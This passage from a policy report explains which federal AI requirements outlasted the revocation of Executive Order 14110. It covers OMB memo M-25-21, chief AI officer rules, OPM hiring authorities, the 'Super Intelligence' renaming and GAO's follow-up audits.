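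Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who studies government use of AI, praised OPM's direct-hire authority but warned that without a forecast and a job series the talent surge could become a "talent blip", according to Stanford Law School. OPM has since addressed the lack of a forecast. A job series would also make AI staff easier to count, because the government could look them up in its personnel records instead of asking each agency for a number.

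It might also help with recruitment, though agencies can fix part of that problem themselves. In GovCIO Media's *Federal AI Chiefs Laud Hiring Authorities in Search for AI Talent*, Michael Boyce, who directed the Homeland Security AI Corps, complained that many AI specialists do not know what an "IT specialist" is. His team had advertised for an "artificial intelligence technology expert" instead.

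## Which requirements survived the revocation of the order

Three of the 13 requirements survived the order's revocation. OMB must still run the CAIO Council, keep its AI guidance up to date and tell agencies how to report their uses of AI. The other ten either lapsed or were one-off tasks that offices had already finished. Some results of those tasks are still usable, including OPM's direct-hire authority.

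### From the order to M-25-21

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148. The revocation ended the order's own requirements but, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out, did not address what agencies had already done under the order. M-24-10 therefore stayed in force, including its requirement that each agency have a chief AI officer.

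Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which called for a revision of M-24-10. OMB issued the replacement, M-25-21, on 3 April 2025. That memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, expressly rescinds M-24-10. The older memo had outlasted the order by 73 days, and agencies were never without a rule requiring a CAIO.

Brookings judged the new guidance similar to what it replaced, which is about right for CAIOs, the council and the inventories. The tone did change, and the administration presented the new memo as a break with the past. In the White House announcement (2025), Greg Barbaccia of OMB blamed slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

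### How to tell whether a requirement still binds

A requirement lasts as long as its legal source does, and some requirements have more than one source. Four kinds matter here:

- **The order.** Anything that rested on it alone ended on 20 January 2025.
- **An OMB memo.** It binds agencies until OMB withdraws or replaces it. M-24-10 has gone and M-25-21 took its place.
- **A statute.** Only Congress can repeal it, though several of the AI statutes have end dates.
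- **An OPM authority.** It lasts until its own end date, or until OPM withdraws it.

The requirement to inventory AI use cases survives in a 2022 law and in OMB memorandum M-25-21. Section 10.1(e) of the order required OMB to issue instructions for the inventories every year, and that requirement ended with the order. But the section also cited section 7225 of the Advancing American AI Act, which requires OMB to make agencies keep inventories. According to GAO, that duty began in February 2023 and runs for five years, so it ends in February 2028. M-25-21 separately requires most agencies to update their inventories at least once a year, with no end date, and commits OMB to issuing detailed instructions.

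Whether a requirement survived also depends on whether the task was meant to continue. An instruction to hold a meeting, for example, had no further effect once the meeting took place in 2023.

| Requirement | Legal source apart from the order | Position since the revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Establish the White House AI Council | None | Lapsed |
| Convene the CAIO Council | M-25-21 | Binding until 3 April 2030, unless OMB extends it |
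| Issue guidance to agencies on the use of AI | AI in Government Act of 2020 | Binding; next update due by 3 April 2027, then every two years until 2037 |
| Issue instructions for use-case inventories | Advancing American AI Act; M-25-21 | Binding |
| Issue a FedRAMP framework for new technologies | None for the framework | Lapsed; its guaranteed two years would have ended on 27 June 2026 |
| Consider giving AI projects priority for technology funding | None | Finished in 2023 |
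| Convene the AI and Technology Talent Task Force | None | Lapsed |
| Identify priority mission areas, talent and hiring routes | None | Finished; the priorities no longer bind anyone |
| Develop recruitment plans and begin to carry them out | None | Lapsed |
| Review the need for hiring and workplace flexibility | OPM's own authority, for the direct hire that resulted | Review finished; direct hire runs to 31 December 2028 unless OPM ends it sooner |
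| Consider excepted service appointments | OPM's memo, but only for work on the order | Finished; probably no use for new appointments |
| Coordinate pooled hiring across agencies | None for this exercise | Finished |
| Issue guidance on pay flexibilities | None for the memo; the pay tools rest on statutes and OPM rules | Finished; the tools remain |

GAO's September 2025 list of current AI requirements includes all three surviving duties. Congress would have to act to remove OMB's duty to issue guidance, but OMB could abolish the CAIO Council and the CAIO posts by amending its own memo.

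There is little doubt that the White House AI Council did not survive the revocation, because the order was its only legal basis. GAO's later report also offers some evidence. In 2024, GAO counted the council among seven bodies with a major role in overseeing federal AI, but a year later it named ten such groups and left the council out. The omission alone would prove little, because the CAIO Council is missing from both lists.

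### The tools and programmes left behind

The revocation probably affected the two hiring permissions in OPM's December 2023 memo differently. Direct hire covers AI-related jobs in general. Agencies could make the excepted service appointments only for work that helped carry out the order, so that permission probably lapsed when the order was revoked in January 2025. OPM might read its memo more broadly, but an agency would be unwise to rely on that without asking.

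Section 10.1(f) of the order required the FedRAMP framework to apply for at least two years from the date GSA issued it. After the revocation, nothing in the order stopped GSA from dropping or rewriting the framework early, and the two years have now passed. FedRAMP itself did not depend on the order, since it dates from 2011 and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. It was still operating in August 2026, when *GSA to reinstate FedRAMP director, taps Treasury CIO for 3 roles* (Robles, 2026) reported that GSA was about to bring back the programme's director.

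The Technology Modernization Fund was also created by statute, in 2017, so its future is up to Congress. Any priority the fund's board gave to AI projects could have ended before Biden left office, because the order suggested a minimum of only one year.

The recruiting programmes had different legal foundations:

- **U.S. Digital Service:** On the day he revoked the AI order, Trump signed Executive Order 14158, which renamed the service the U.S. DOGE Service and gave it a new mission under the Department of Government Efficiency. It kept its initials, USDS, which can confuse anyone reading GAO's tables now.
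- **Presidential Innovation Fellows:** A 2017 statute, the TALENT Act, wrote this programme into law, so no executive order can abolish it. The law does not fix how many fellows GSA must take.
- **U.S. Digital Corps:** GSA set this up in 2021 without a statute of its own, which makes it the easiest of the three to close.

### Chief AI Officers after M-25-21

OMB memorandum M-25-21 gave every agency until 2 June 2025 to "retain or designate" a chief AI officer, and OMB until 2 July to convene the council of these officers. Agencies could therefore keep the officials they had named in 2024. The post is the same apart from a few changes.

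| | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum grade outside the CFO Act agencies | GS-15 | GS-14 |
| Holding another post as well | Allowed with significant AI expertise; at CFO Act agencies, AI also had to be a primary part of the job | Allowed with significant AI expertise |
| Who can waive a minimum risk practice | The CAIO, who must report it to OMB | The same |
| Who can decide that a presumed risky system is not one | The CAIO | An "appropriate agency official", who must notify the CAIO |
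| Deadline for the minimum risk practices | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

The change in the fourth row deserves the most attention. Under the old memo, a programme manager who thought a system did not actually affect anyone's rights had to persuade the CAIO. Under the new one, the manager's own superior may be able to make that decision and send the CAIO the paperwork. The CAIO can still reopen the matter at any time, and the agency must publish a summary of each decision. But most CAIOs had a second job in 2024, and those who do may not review these decisions closely.

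OMB also requires agencies to report a vacancy or a change of CAIO within 30 days. These reports go to OMB, not the public, so outsiders still have to compile the list from agency websites and the press. The Stanford count predates the change of administration, so it doesn't show who holds the posts now.

Turnover has affected even the most prominent posts. Greg Barbaccia was both the federal chief information officer and a chief AI officer (CAIO), according to an OMB spokesperson quoted in *Greg Barbaccia to leave federal CIO role at end of August* (DiMolfetta, 2026). His departure therefore left two jobs open at OMB, which supervises every other agency's CAIO.

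At the Defense Department the equivalent official is Cameron Stanley, who came from Amazon Web Services, according to *Leadership*, a page on the website of the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The CDAO reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the department had it report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead, according to GAO. M-25-21 does not forbid this change. It requires CAIOs to be senior enough to deal regularly with the deputy secretary, which is still possible from one level down, though presumably harder.

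### New titles

In late September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order covers correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, but not statutes (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). A State Department cable exempted legal language and historical records but applied the change to official titles too (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*), so a "chief AI officer" becomes a "chief super intelligence officer".

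The Pentagon went further and renamed the whole CDAO the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November, giving it a new web address, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Existing programmes and partnerships were to continue without interruption. Vincent's *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) reported that, less than two weeks later, experts were urging the department to publish more about the office, as it had done under the old name.

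The change in terminology does not affect who has to appoint a CAIO or what the official must do. The September order defines Super Intelligence by pointing to an existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence. Giella found both terms on the websites of several departments, sometimes on the same page, so anyone checking whether an agency has filled the post should search for both titles. An agency with no "chief AI officer" page may have updated the title on its website.

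### Recruitment after the talent surge

The revocation eliminated the task force that had counted the surge's recruits, so there is no official total after November 2024. No published record confirms the former recruiter's estimate that only about a tenth of them stayed, but it is plausible given how deeply the new administration cut the workforce.

M-25-21 has no equivalent of the AI talent surge. OMB "strongly encouraged" agencies to recruit and keep people with AI skills, and suggested looking for those who had already built and run AI systems in demanding settings. The memo set no hiring target or deadline. The closest it came to a staffing obligation was requiring CFO Act agencies to address how they would recruit and train staff in their public AI strategies, due by 30 September 2025.

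In December 2025, OPM launched a separate recruitment drive, the U.S. Tech Force, which aimed to bring in about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, for two-year terms. That target is roughly four times the final number of people hired in the surge.

However, an IT official at the Agriculture Department said staff losses had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop when using AI (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). M-25-21 requires suitable human oversight of high-impact AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The remark suggests that this rule will be hard to follow in a department with fewer people. It does not show that Agriculture has broken the rule, since most government uses of AI are more mundane.

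### What GAO has done since

GAO made no recommendations in the 2024 report. It usually lists each recommendation on its website and records whether the agency has acted, but it did not track the 13 requirements this way. When the order was revoked four months later, GAO had no open recommendation that would have prompted it to check what had happened to the task force or the FedRAMP framework.

A year to the day after the 2024 report, GAO published a list of 94 current AI requirements with government-wide effect, drawn from five laws, six executive orders and three OMB memos. Fifteen of them applied to OMB and nine to OSTP. GAO's summary has no row for OPM, which is not very surprising because the list includes only requirements with work still to come, and OPM's four requirements in the 2024 report were one-off tasks.

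The new report describes what agencies must do but does not assess whether they have done it, so it is not evidence that compliance improved or got worse after the revocation. Such an assessment would also have been difficult, because several of the 2024 assessments had relied on interviews with OMB and OSTP, and both offices declined to meet the auditors for the new report. GAO therefore could not have repeated the 2024 work in the same way. OSTP did send written feedback, but OMB did not respond when GAO asked for comments on the draft.

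The 35 recommendations from December 2023 are the closest thing to a running record, and it is not an encouraging one. GAO's count of those implemented was still stuck at four in July 2025. The list on GAO's website has the other 31 open:

| Subject of the recommendations | Number | Implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and complete the agency's use-case inventory | 15 | 0 |
| Plan to bring AI systems into line with a 2020 executive order, or retire them | 10 | 0 |
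| Review powers to regulate AI and send OMB a plan | 4 | 1 |
| Government-wide tasks for OMB, OSTP and OPM | 6 | 3 |

One of the four successes has since lost its basis. GAO had asked OMB to publish a roadmap for its AI guidance, and closed the recommendation in July 2024 because it considered Executive Order 14110, with its list of tasks and deadlines, to be such a roadmap. Trump revoked the order six months later, but GAO still marks the recommendation as implemented.

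The 31 open items probably make agencies look worse than they are. The newest note on the page dates from August 2024, and many agencies had told GAO they would finish by the end of that year or in January 2025. Agencies have since had to file new inventories under new instructions, and some may have fixed the problems without GAO recording it. One recommendation is addressed to the U.S. Agency for International Development. The State Department took over that agency's remaining aid work in July 2025, so the recommendation may never be closed in the usual way.

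In 2026, GAO went back to checking individual agencies. Its *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined 13 AI purchases at the Defense Department, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and GSA. OMB had told agencies to share what they learned from buying AI. None of the four was ready to, because their policies did not require staff to collect those lessons, a gap the 2024 audit could not have found. GAO made one recommendation to each agency, and all four agreed.

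In October 2026, GAO examined how the Defense Department carries out its "Responsible AI" policy, which is meant to keep AI systems safe, lawful and trustworthy while speeding up their adoption. Officials reported 378 uses of AI across the department as of February. The department is exempt from the inventory requirement, so there is no public list to check that number against. GAO found that the office in charge had problems with staffing and collaboration. It recommended that the office act on its workforce needs and define members' roles and how often they meet in the forum where the department's components discuss these issues.

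GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on similar matters, because the department had acted on so few of them. Between March 2022 and December 2023, GAO made 14 recommendations on the department's AI strategy, purchasing and workforce. By August 2024 the department had implemented one, by agreeing on common terms for its AI work. Three of the 14 concerned staffing. The department had not assigned anyone to finish identifying its AI workforce or set a timetable for doing so.
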